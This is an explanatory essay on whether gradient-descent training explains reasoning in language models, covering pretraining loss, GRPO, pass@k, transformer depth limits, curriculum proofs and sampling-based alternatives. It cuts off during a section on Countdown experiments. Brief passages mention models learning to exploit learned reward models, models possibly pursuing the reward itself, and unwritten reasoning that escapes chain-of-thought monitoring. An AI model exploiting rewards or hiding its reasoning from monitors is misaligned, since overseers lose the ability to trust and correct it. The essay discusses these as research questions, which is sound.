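# Does Ordinary Optimisation Explain Reasoning in Language Models?

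## How language models are trained and what is in dispute

A language model is a computer program that reads text and assigns a probability to each thing that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on very large language models. Since about 2024, the strongest models have worked through hard problems in writing before they answer. They split a problem into steps, check what they have so far, and go back when an approach fails. These behaviours appeared while an automatic procedure adjusted the numbers inside the model, and no programmer wrote them in. Researchers disagree about how much of this behaviour the procedure explains.

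People who disagree about whether ordinary optimisation explains reasoning in language models still agree that ordinary training produced the finished models. But knowing how a model was produced does not always settle what it is now or what it will do next. How much ordinary training explains depends on what it consists of.

### Pretraining

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Developers fix the list of possible tokens in advance, and it may have 100,000 or 200,000 entries. The model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model has many billions of them. The network passes the tokens through a stack of layers and produces a probability for every token on the list. Each pass through the stack is called a forward pass and yields one new token. To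 write a paragraph, the program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers start with random parameters and feed the model a sequence of real text. The model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. The program then computes how bad the predictions were and updates the parameters to make the same text more probable (Greene, 2026, *Compression and Intelligence*).

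The measure of how badly it went is the next-token loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. A model that gave the word a probability of 0.2 incurs a loss of 1.61, one that gave it 0.5 incurs 0.69, and complete certainty would cost nothing. The loss on a whole text of T tokens is the average:

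L(θ) = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, θ. For each parameter, the program calculates how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed very slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, and each update moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction: new θ = old θ − η × gradient, where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text.

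The training rule does not refer to arithmetic, logic or truth, but some texts are hard to predict without them. A network that can multiply will put a high probability on "408" after "17 × 24 =". Gradient descent changes the parameters in whatever way raises that probability, whether the change helps the network multiply or, if the line appears often enough in the training data, merely stores the line. The loss on that token is the same in both cases, which is one reason we cannot tell from a low loss how a model gets its answers.

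A model that has been through pretraining but no further training is called a base model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the other methods of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. He also published the loss of OpenAI's base models on code kept out of their training data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that the models gave the correct next token a (geometric) average probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, differences that look small given how much more capable the models became.

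*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. Because OpenAI's models improved a great deal during the slower period, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining. That is probably the natural reading, but it is a loose one because OpenAI changed its list of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects a per-token average, and the sample of held-out code is small.

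### Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards

The main stage after pretraining is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Developers often add a shorter stage between the two, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers under the same next-token loss as in pretraining. Pretraining accounted for 90 to 99% of all training computation when the European Union drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Post-training for reasoning can now account for a significant share.

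The score is usually an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The checker can be as simple as a comparison between the last number and the known solution to a mathematics problem. For a program, it runs tests, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) also includes theorem provers as checkers. The alternative is a process reward, which scores the intermediate steps. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the trade-off between the two. Outcome rewards are reliable when the checker is, but they don't directly show which steps helped. Process rewards do, but their scores come from another learned model, which can be biased and which the model in training can learn to exploit. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, cited the risk of such exploitation as its reason for avoiding learned reward models on reasoning tasks.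 It rewarded correct final answers and a prescribed format, and did not score the content of the reasoning.

A mathematical obstacle stands in the way of using such a score. Gradient descent needs slopes, and "correct" has none: an answer does not become slightly more correct when a parameter changes slightly. What does change smoothly is the probability that the model writes a given answer. The policy gradient exploits this. In the form that Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives, the update for a question x and a sampled answer y is

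(R − b) × Σ gradient of ln p(token t of y | x, earlier tokens of y)

where R is the reward and b a baseline, roughly the reward one would have expected. If the answer did better than the baseline, every token in it becomes more probable in its context. If it did worse, every token becomes less probable. All tokens of one answer share a single multiplier, so in a solution of 200 tokens with one bad step, the 199 innocent ones take the same blame. Only over many samples does the difference between good and bad steps emerge.

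The methods differ mainly in the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the one that has become standard for reasoning, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. It samples a group of answers to the same question and uses the group as its own yardstick. The multiplier for answer i, its advantage, is

A = (reward of answer i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The positive and negative advantages cancel, since 2 × 1.73 equals 6 × 0.58 up to rounding. For a fraction p of correct answers, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives advantages of +√((1−p)/p) for the correct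 ones and −√(p/(1−p)) for the others. Some versions, including the one in *SPPO* (2026), compute the standard deviation with n − 1 instead of n, which gives +1.62 and −0.54 for the same eight answers.

A correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer. If only one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the hardest questions, where only a few samples succeed, can therefore supply a strong signal. But if all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) lists this as one of GRPO's weaknesses on questions that are too easy or too hard.

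DeepSeek's full objective has two further terms. One limits how much a single update can gain from changing an answer's probability, and the other penalises drift away from a reference model. For GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that under mild assumptions the success probability settles above the reference model's, which agrees with the improvement seen in practice. The theorem covers only how often the model succeeds. The improvement could come from more frequent use of a method the model already had or from a new method, and much of the dispute is about which of these happens.

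### Counting what a model can solve

To compare a base model with its trained successor, researchers need a measure that gives rare successes their due. The usual one is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent try,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When p = 0.001, a single try almost always fails, but the chance of at least one success in k = 1024 tries is about 0.64. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) uses pass@k at large k to mark the limit of what a model can solve.

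Because p is unknown, researchers estimate pass@k by drawing n answers, counting the c correct ones, and computing the share of all possible sets of k of those answers that contain at least one correct answer. This share is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. *Flat-RLVR* (2026), for instance, draws 256 answers per problem and averages the result over a benchmark's problems. Replacing p with c/n in the first formula would understate pass@k on average.

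A base model that solves a problem with probability p = 0.001 per attempt may succeed when tested with k = 1024 attempts, but it will rarely get a training signal from that problem. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question during training, and the chance that such a group contains even one correct answer is about 1.6%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds a loss on such problems. After training, a model may answer better on the first try yet solve fewer distinct problems over many tries.

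However, pass@k counts every right answer, whatever produced it. Every answer in AIME, an American mathematics competition often used to test models, is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly at random would be right with probability p = 0.001 on each try, giving it a pass@1024 of 0.64. Models do not guess uniformly, but Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, inspected base models' solutions and found that they often reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning. Their stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a try only if the written reasoning is correct too.

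### What counts as reasoning

Bista defines a reasoning trajectory as a task, a series of intermediate steps, and a final answer, and leaves open what form the steps take. The familiar form is the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Researchers look in this text for places where the model breaks the task into parts, checks a result (for example, by substituting a solution back into the equation), or backtracks, which means dropping one approach and trying another. They can observe and count these behaviours, but the presence of the behaviours alone does not prove anything. Bista warns that a long answer does not necessarily preserve correctness from step to step.

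A model can also carry out reasoning steps within a single forward pass, without writing them down. Asked where the writer of *Emma* was born, it may name the village at once. Its earlier layers may identify Jane Austen and its later layers may then get from her to Steventon, or the model may have stored the link from *Emma* to Steventon directly. The output is the same in both cases. Models seem to do more of this unwritten reasoning as pretraining improves. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that a lower base-model loss is associated with a greater ability to do tasks without written reasoning. An account of reasoning that covers only the visible text would therefore leave out a growing part of it.

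### Where the disagreement lies

"Gradient descent explains it" is usually shorthand for an explanation with four parts: the update rule, the objective that the rule improves, the data, and the architecture, which is the layout of the network. The update rule explains very little about reasoning, since the same rule trains networks that sort photographs. The objective and the data explain more, and both change between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Pretraining scores predictions of text that mostly came from people, while reinforcement learning scores outcomes and uses the model's own answers as data. Architecture can also matter independently. For example, draganover mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that sends its input through the same layers repeatedly and so leaves more room for reasoning steps that the model doesn't write out.

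Neuroscientists who use artificial networks as models of the brain make the same division, and their experience shows that researchers cannot always tell from a good result which part was responsible for it. *Beyond the reducing valve* cites a large comparison in which quite different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations almost equally well.

Those who think the explanation needs "something more" can mean three separate things.

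They may mean abilities that the base model lacks. In that case, the extra ingredient is additional only to pretraining, because GRPO is also a way of computing gradient steps. This definition also has to limit the number of attempts, because a language model gives practically every string of tokens a nonzero probability. With unlimited sampling, any base model would eventually produce almost any proof.

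They may mean properties that researchers cannot predict from the training rule. A researcher could know the rule, the objective, the data and the architecture in full and still be unable to predict that backtracking would appear, or at what model size. It is unclear whether this reflects something about reasoning or the present state of the theory.

They may instead mean that the finished model has goals, and that its behaviour is harder to predict without taking those goals into account. The verb "incentivize", often used in the literature, is ambiguous on this point. To "incentivize" reasoning can describe how developers set up the rewards, or it can suggest that the model pursues those rewards.

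There are six competing views on these questions. The sufficiency view is that gradient descent and suitable data are enough to explain reasoning, as they are for any other skill a network acquires. The selection view is that pretraining supplies the reasoning and reinforcement learning makes it more probable; its main source is Yue and colleagues. On the construction view, reinforcement learning builds procedures the base model did not have. Its adherents cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. On the emergence view, reasoning is a property of the whole trained system that nobody could have inferred from the training rule. The retrieval view is that models mostly recall and recombine solutions from their training data, so there is less reasoning to explain than there seems to be. The goal view is that training leaves a model with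 aims of its own, possibly including the reward itself, and that any adequate account of what the model does must include them.

Selection and construction cannot both be right about how a model came to solve the same problem. The sufficiency view is compatible with either, and the goal view is compatible with almost any account of where the model's skills came from.

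## The case that gradient descent and suitable data are enough

The best support for the sufficiency view comes from proofs. When the network and the task are simple enough, researchers can describe the whole training process in equations and prove that the network learns a recognisable step-by-step procedure. They can use the same equations to show when training fails, which depends largely on the data.

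### Why one pass is not enough

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks in which a mechanism called attention lets each token use information from the tokens before it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at once. One forward pass can therefore do a lot of work in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many operations it can do one after another, however long the problem is.

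Complexity theorists study limits of this kind with circuits, which are networks of simple logical gates. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input grows. Their gates can take any number of inputs and include MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. In the class NC1, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds only a constant number of layers. In both classes, the number of gates may grow no faster than a polynomial in the input's length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and theorists widely believe that some problems in NC1 are not in TC0.

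A shell game shows the difference. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and we have a long list of shuffles. To find where the ball ends up, we can merge neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, rather than follow the list in order. A list of 1,024 shuffles takes ten rounds, and a list of 2,048 takes eleven. The depth grows with the logarithm of the length, so the problem is in NC1. A classic theorem shows that it is also as hard as any problem in NC1. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no circuit of constant depth can solve the shell game at every length.

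*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth that answers in one pass can solve only problems in the class TC0, or in a smaller class if it calculates with a fixed number of digits. Writing out steps lifts this limit, because the model can feed an intermediate result from its last layer back into its first. With T steps, a transformer can simulate any circuit of T gates, computing one gate per token. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the length of the input, the transformer stays in its original class. The theory also fits an older finding that models do no better than with a direct answer when they write a row of dots of the same length instead of steps, since dots carry no intermediate results forward.

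Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the five-cup problem. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five positions. With written steps, the networks solved the problem. The researchers then trained other networks to predict the same intermediate results but did not let them read those results back in. These networks also failed, which suggests that having more to learn from does not alone explain why the steps helped.

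These results concern what some setting of the weights could compute, and they don't show that training would find that setting. They also apply to problems of unlimited length, but a deep network may well follow a short list of shuffles in one pass.

### The two-chain task

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) ask in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* whether a model learns the intermediate steps when the reward depends only on the final answer. Their task uses two chains of n numbered points. With n = 4, the chains might be 3→7→1→5 and 8→2→6→4. The prompt lists the six arrows in scrambled order and ends with a starting point, say 7. The model then writes one point after another and stops as soon as it writes the end of either chain. The reward is 1 if it stops at 5, the end of the chain that contains 7, and 0 if it stops at 4, regardless of the points it wrote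 along the way.

The shell game can be translated into this task, so if the conjecture about TC0 and NC1 holds, no transformer of fixed depth can reliably name the correct end in one pass once the chains are long enough. A transformer with a single layer can do it if it writes out the steps. At each step, it finds the arrow that leaves the current point and writes the point at the arrow's head.

But other solutions earn the same reward as the direct route. A model could move back and forth along the correct chain, almost never cross to the other one, and eventually reach the right end. Suppose it starts at the beginning of its chain, ten arrows from the end, and steps backwards three times out of four whenever it can. By the standard formula for such random walks, it would take about 88,500 steps on average, compared with ten by the direct route.

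Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that policy gradient still arrives at the direct route, provided that the training questions include easy ones, which start near the end of their chain. Let n be the length of the chains, c the share of questions that start within some fixed distance of the end, and ε the error tolerated at each step. After a training time of order n²/(cε²), the model steps forward with probability at least 1 − ε from every point, including starting points farther from the end than any in training. The bound quadruples when the chains double in length and doubles when the share of easy questions halves.

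A companion theorem covers training without easy questions. If every starting point is at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n. Both theorems use the same network, update rule and reward, and differ only in the mix of questions.

### Why easy examples make the difference

The proof turns on what happens when the model loses the thread, which here means jumping to a point at least two places nearer to or farther from an end, often on the other chain. Because the two chains look alike to the model, after such a jump it is equally likely to finish at either end. If h is the probability of at least one jump, and S the probability of success without any, then

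probability of a correct answer = (1 − h) × S + ½ × h

Suppose the model has a 0.2 chance of a jump at each step and makes no other mistakes. On a question two steps from the end, it avoids jumps with probability 0.8² = 0.64 and is right 82% of the time. On a question 20 steps from the end, it avoids jumps with probability 0.8²⁰, about 0.012, and is right 50.6% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

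Policy gradient depends on how much the expected reward changes when the model changes slightly. Suppose an update lowers the risk of a jump from 0.20 to 0.19. Success rises from 82.0% to 82.8% on two-step questions, from 50.6% to 50.7% on 20-step questions, and by less than a billionth on 100-step questions. A model trained only on long questions therefore gets almost no gradient. The problem would be worse in practice, because the theorem assumes exact average gradients. A real training run estimates them from a handful of sampled answers, and a difference this small would be lost in the noise.

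Training on easy questions helps a model answer hard ones because the same weights produce every step. Once the model has learned to follow an arrow near the end of a chain, it can follow one anywhere in the chain.

The formula also suggests why training favours the direct route even without a penalty on length. Every detour adds steps, and at each step the model could mistakenly switch chains. This argument requires a real risk of switching, so the theorem assumes that the untrained model has some minimum probability of doing so. Without that assumption, the model might start close to a wasteful solution that already earns nearly full reward.

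Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, carry the analysis further with a task closer to the shell game. Their network can already apply a single operation and has to learn which one comes next. For a question of L steps, they find that the gradient is proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

where Δ is the probability of the correct next state minus that of an unrelated wrong one. At Δ = 0.8, other things being equal, a 5-step question produces about 7,500 times the gradient of a 45-step question. At Δ = 0.99 it produces only 1.5 times as much. Short questions therefore raise Δ until longer ones begin to contribute, and nobody has to arrange the questions in order of difficulty. If the gaps between lengths are too large, progress stalls for a long time and then comes abruptly.

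In the same setting, training on worked solutions gets past the flat region because every step receives its own feedback. The network can learn the task when given the steps, so the obstacle is the outcome reward.

The pattern also appeared when Huang and colleagues trained real language models to multiply. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, passed 90% accuracy within 100 updates when it trained on products of two three-digit or two four-digit numbers. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy was still zero after 1,000 updates. In training on mixtures of lengths, accuracy rose on the harder lengths one after another if the gaps between lengths were small, but stayed at zero on the hardest length throughout if the gaps were large.

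### Tests on reasoning problems

Multiplication, like the theory's setting, has one obvious measure of difficulty. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested their own prediction on a slightly less tidy task, solving systems of equations in 15 variables, each of which is 0 or 1. Each equation defines one variable from up to two others, the equations appear in scrambled order, and the model must find the value of one variable. Difficulty is the length of the longest chain of dependencies leading to that variable. They trained two ordinary language models of about three billion parameters with GRPO for 800 updates. The reward depended on the final answer and the prescribed format, and the prompt gave no advice on how to reason. They then tested the models on 1,000 problems of the hardest level.

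| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| All levels up to the hardest | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| Levels up to 10 only | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Every answer is 0 or 1, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The models learned almost nothing from training on exactly the kind of problem in the test. They learned the task almost completely from a mixture of problems, and still did well when the mixture left out the hardest ones.

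A mixture is also more varied, so the variety might have helped rather than the easier problems. To separate the two, the researchers compared training sets that each had three difficulty levels. Qwen reached 96.8% after training on levels 5, 10 and 15, but 52.9% after training on levels 13, 14 and 15, so variety alone evidently does not help.

They ran a similar comparison on a 100-million-parameter model pretrained on worked solutions to arithmetic problems with up to ten operations. The test problems needed 20 operations, and the model had 128 attempts at each. It solved 84.8% of them after training on problems of 10 to 20 operations, and 43.2% after training on 20-operation problems alone. The "easy" problems were at the upper limit of what the model had seen in pretraining.

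To find out how the trained Qwen model reached its answers, Ran-Milo and colleagues gave it a version of the equation task in which the relevant variables form a single chain. The efficient procedure is to trace the chain back from the variable in question to a known value, then calculate forwards. Another language model, GPT-5.1, checked 100 of the correct solutions and classified 98 as following this procedure. This is good evidence that the trained model does not take unnecessary steps. It is weaker evidence that training created the procedure, because the check covered only the trained model, and an instruction-tuned model may well have used a similar procedure before this training. The check was also limited to the written solutions, which need not match the computation inside the network.

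Language models trained only on very simple equation problems did not learn to solve the hard ones, a result that fits the theory less well. In the two-chain task, by contrast, a small transformer trained only on starting points within four steps of the end solved every test question, up to eleven steps away. The language models evidently have to learn something about long problems from longer problems, perhaps how to keep track of many intermediate values, and nothing in the theorem corresponds to this.

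### Steps from next-token prediction

These results all concern reinforcement learning, but earlier work suggests that next-token prediction can itself make intermediate steps useful. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) ask why thinking a question through should improve the answer when it brings in no new information about the world.

Their explanation is that training data are local. An encyclopedia's page on France names Paris as the capital, and the page on Paris describes the city's climate, but few pages give the climate of France's capital in those words. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can combine two facts it has learned well. If it answers directly, it must rely on a connection it has rarely or never seen.

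Suppose A, B and C are yes-or-no variables, and C depends on A only through B. A and B agree 90% of the time, as do B and C, whichever value they take. If A is yes, the probability that C is yes is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model trained only on pairs of A with B and B with C has no data on A and C together, so without any other information its direct estimate will be about 0.5. If it first writes a value for B and then one for C, its answers will average near 0.82. Prystawski and colleagues prove more generally that, in chains of variables, a model trained only on neighbouring pairs gives less biased estimates for distant pairs when it goes through the variables in between. They call the difference the reasoning gap.

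They then trained a small transformer from scratch on artificial worlds of 100 linked variables. Each training sample showed only part of a world, and certain pairs of variables never appeared together. The model was tested on estimating how one variable in such a pair depends on the other. When the training samples had shown clusters of variables that influence each other, the model did much better if it wrote out other variables first, and it chose useful ones without help. In about 70% of cases, its choices covered every route by which one variable could influence the other.

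The controls make this more convincing. Writing irrelevant variables did not help. Steps did not help substantially when samples showed nearly all the variables at once, and the model did badly when the clusters did not match the real influences. The model estimated pairs that had appeared together in training almost perfectly without steps. Local data also reduced the amount of training needed. A model trained on complete samples, including the test pairs, needed more than three times as much training before its direct answers were as good as the locally trained model's answers with steps.

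This is probably the most persuasive case for the sufficiency view. The model gets no reward for reasoning, and no one labels any of the data as reasoning steps. Reasoning helps because of how the data are distributed. However, the worlds are very simple, and a step consists only of naming a variable and its value. The experiment does not show that the same mechanism explains a model's ability to plan a proof.

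*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can produce a two-stage procedure for finding the path from the root of a tree to a given leaf. The first stage traces the path up from the leaf and writes it down, which is easy because every point has only one parent. The second stage reverses that path. Working down from the root would be hard, because nothing near a fork shows which branch leads to the leaf.

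A one-layer transformer learns this task with two attention heads, which are units that look up information in parallel. One head finds the next point on the path, while the other tracks the stage and triggers the reversal at the root. Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent, starting with all trainable weights at zero, produces this arrangement, and that the trained network works on trees it has not seen. In their experiments, networks trained only on trees with two branches at every fork also handled irregular trees.

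Like the procedure that GPT-5.1 found in Qwen's solutions, this one traces back to a known starting point and then works forwards. But this network was trained with much more guidance. Its training data contained the correct output for every step, including a marker for the current stage, so the data showed when to switch direction. The proof shows that gradient descent can store such a procedure in a very small network, but not how a model would discover it without worked examples.

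### How far the proofs reach

The two-chain theorem describes a transformer much simpler than a language model. The transformer has one layer and uses linear attention, which omits the step that normally turns attention scores into proportions. Only the attention weights change during training, and the updates are continuous and exact. The network starts out treating all points alike, and a filter restricts its output to points other than the last one it wrote. The positive theorem also requires that the training set contain no questions of medium difficulty, a condition that Ran-Milo and colleagues think is probably an artefact of the proof.

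Their experiments relax most of the proof's conditions. They trained the same kind of small one-layer network from random weights, using ordinary policy gradient on sampled answers and letting all the weights change. On chains of 4, 8 and 12 points with starting points at every distance, accuracy was 100%, 100% and 99.3%, and the networks took the direct route in 100%, 99.3% and 94.2% of cases. The experiments with Qwen and Llama also drop the restriction to one linear layer. The theorem's predictions about easy and hard questions therefore hold well beyond the conditions of the proof, at least on tasks with a similar structure.

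The theorem also assumes that the model begins with a weak preference for stepping forwards over stepping backwards. Ran-Milo and colleagues present this as the minimal competence that pretraining supplies, and do not list it among the assumptions their experiments show to be inessential. But their small networks started with random weights of around 0.00000001, and so had practically no preference, yet they still learned. Such a head start may therefore be unnecessary on short chains, but it is hard to do without in language models, because a model that cannot yet read the question will never find the answer by chance.

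The proofs mainly leave unexplained how a reasoner finds a path before following it. In the two-chain task, the possible steps are given and each is a single lookup, whereas someone facing a real problem has to work out what the steps are. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover planning or search, and that hard problems can differ from easy ones in more than length, for instance by requiring rare skills.

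The two-chain theorem also doesn't explain why models check their work or backtrack. Going back on a chain is always wasteful, and the theorem shows that training removes it. Backtracking is only useful in a task with dead ends. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies such a task, using policy gradient to train a transformer on branching trees. The transformer carries out a randomised depth-first search, following one branch to its end and then returning to try another. This extends the proofs to backtracking, one of the disputed behaviours, though still in an artificial setting.

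The view also risks becoming true by definition. If "suitable data" means whatever data produce reasoning, then suitable data will always be enough. The theorems avoid this because they define an easy question before training, by its distance from the end of the chain. The equation experiments partly avoid it, since the researchers could state in advance which mixtures should fail. The problem is harder to avoid with multiplication, where what counts as an easy problem depends on what a model can already do when reinforcement learning begins. With the same training method, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned nothing from five-digit problems alone, while a newer four-billion-parameter model learned from six-digit problems alone.

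## The case that pretraining supplies reasoning and reinforcement learning selects it

On the selection view, what a model can already do when reinforcement learning begins matters for reasoning in general, as it did for the two Qwen models that learned to multiply. Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it writes itself, and a question it never answers correctly gives no training signal. Training can therefore reinforce only methods the model already sometimes uses, and those must have come from pretraining.

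### Reweighting the base model's answers

A short derivation makes the argument more precise. Many versions of reinforcement learning subtract a penalty for drifting away from the base model. For a single question, let π₀(y) be the probability that the base model writes answer y, π(y) the probability that the trained model does, and R(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

J(π) = average of R(y) − β × D(π‖π₀)

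where the average is over answers drawn from π. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the same answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart, and β sets the price of drifting.

To find the best π, define a reweighted version of the base model:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* into the objective gives J(π) = β ln Z − β × D(π‖π*). Z does not depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*.

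With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, a model that started with success rate p ends with

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

If the base model's success rate p is 0.01 and 1/β = 7, then e⁷ is about 1,097 and the new success rate is 10.97/(10.97 + 0.99), or about 92%. If p is zero, the new success rate is zero for every β. The formula also preserves the proportions among correct answers. If the base model reaches the solution by algebra nine times as often as by geometry, so does the optimal model.

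This limits training less than it seems to, since practically no string has a probability of exactly zero. When p is very small, the effect depends heavily on β. At β = 0.04, the multiplier e^(1/β) is about 72 billion, enough to raise a success rate of one in a billion to almost 99%. Many training runs drop the penalty, as does the version of GRPO described in Tan's *Reasoning with RL vs Sampling*. Without it, any model that always answers correctly is optimal, whether or not it resembles the base model.

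In practice, sampling keeps training from reaching such an optimum. At 16 answers per attempt, a run would have to return to the one-in-a-billion question about 60 million times to see a single success. The selection argument therefore has to be about methods that the base model uses too rarely for training to find. Current base models occasionally solve hard problems, as *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) notes of recent models from Alibaba and Nvidia. Large-sample comparisons such as those by Yue and colleagues depend on these occasional successes.

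The formula also treats each question separately, whereas in the two-chain task success on easy questions carried over to hard ones. A defender of the selection view can reply that the base model already had the step that training extended to longer problems. Much of the dispute with the construction view is over whether a long chain of familiar steps counts as a new ability.

### Similar gains without training

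If reinforcement learning mostly makes the base model's better answers more probable, sampling differently from the base model should give much of the same benefit. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests this by raising the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. With α = 4, the value they found best for reasoning, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The method uses no rewards and no correct answers.

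Developers already sharpen the output in a similar way, one token at a time, when they sample at low temperature, but the results can be quite different. Suppose an answer can begin with A, which leads to one answer with probability 0.4, or with B, which leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. Token-by-token sharpening with α = 4 gives A a weight of 0.4⁴ and B a weight of 0.6⁴, so the answer begins with A only 16% of the time. Sharpening whole answers gives A the same weight but B a weight of 3 × 0.2⁴, so the answer begins with A 84% of the time. Sharpening whole answers therefore favours an opening that leads to one very probable answer over one that leads to several mediocre ones.

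There are too many possible answers to compute these probabilities exactly, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their program writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it picks a random earlier position, has the model rewrite everything from there on, and accepts or rejects the new version based on how probable it is under the base model compared with the old one. It does this ten times per block.

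They compared the method with GRPO training on competition mathematics. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba trained largely for mathematics, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Method | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sharpening whole answers | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
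| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH-500, sharpening whole answers gave 87% of the gain from GRPO, and low temperature alone gave 67%. Comparing a trained model with ordinary samples from its base model therefore greatly exaggerates what training added. Sharpening also kept more variety than GRPO. With several attempts per problem, it solved more of MATH-500 than the GRPO model did, and with many attempts it matched the base model. Most of the GRPO model's answers already had a very high probability under the base model.

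The extra sampling uses about nine times as many tokens for every question, while a trained model answers directly. Follow-up work such as *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) uses the model's own uncertainty to guide the sampling. GRPO lowered the HumanEval score of Karan and Du's third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, from 21.3% to 13.4%, so beating GRPO there means little. *What Fundamentally Does Reinforcement Learning Do?* cautions that the other two models both belong to the Qwen2.5 family, which often behaves unusually in such experiments. Two methods can also reach similar scores in different ways, so finding out whether GRPO works by sharpening also requires studies of individual tokens and of activity inside the network.

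### Four habits in a number game

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested the selection view by changing a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers using the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

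Two base models of about three billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, were trained for 250 updates with PPO, another policy gradient method. Both started with low scores. After about 30 updates, Qwen began to write much longer answers and its accuracy climbed. It ended at about 60%, and Llama at about 30%.

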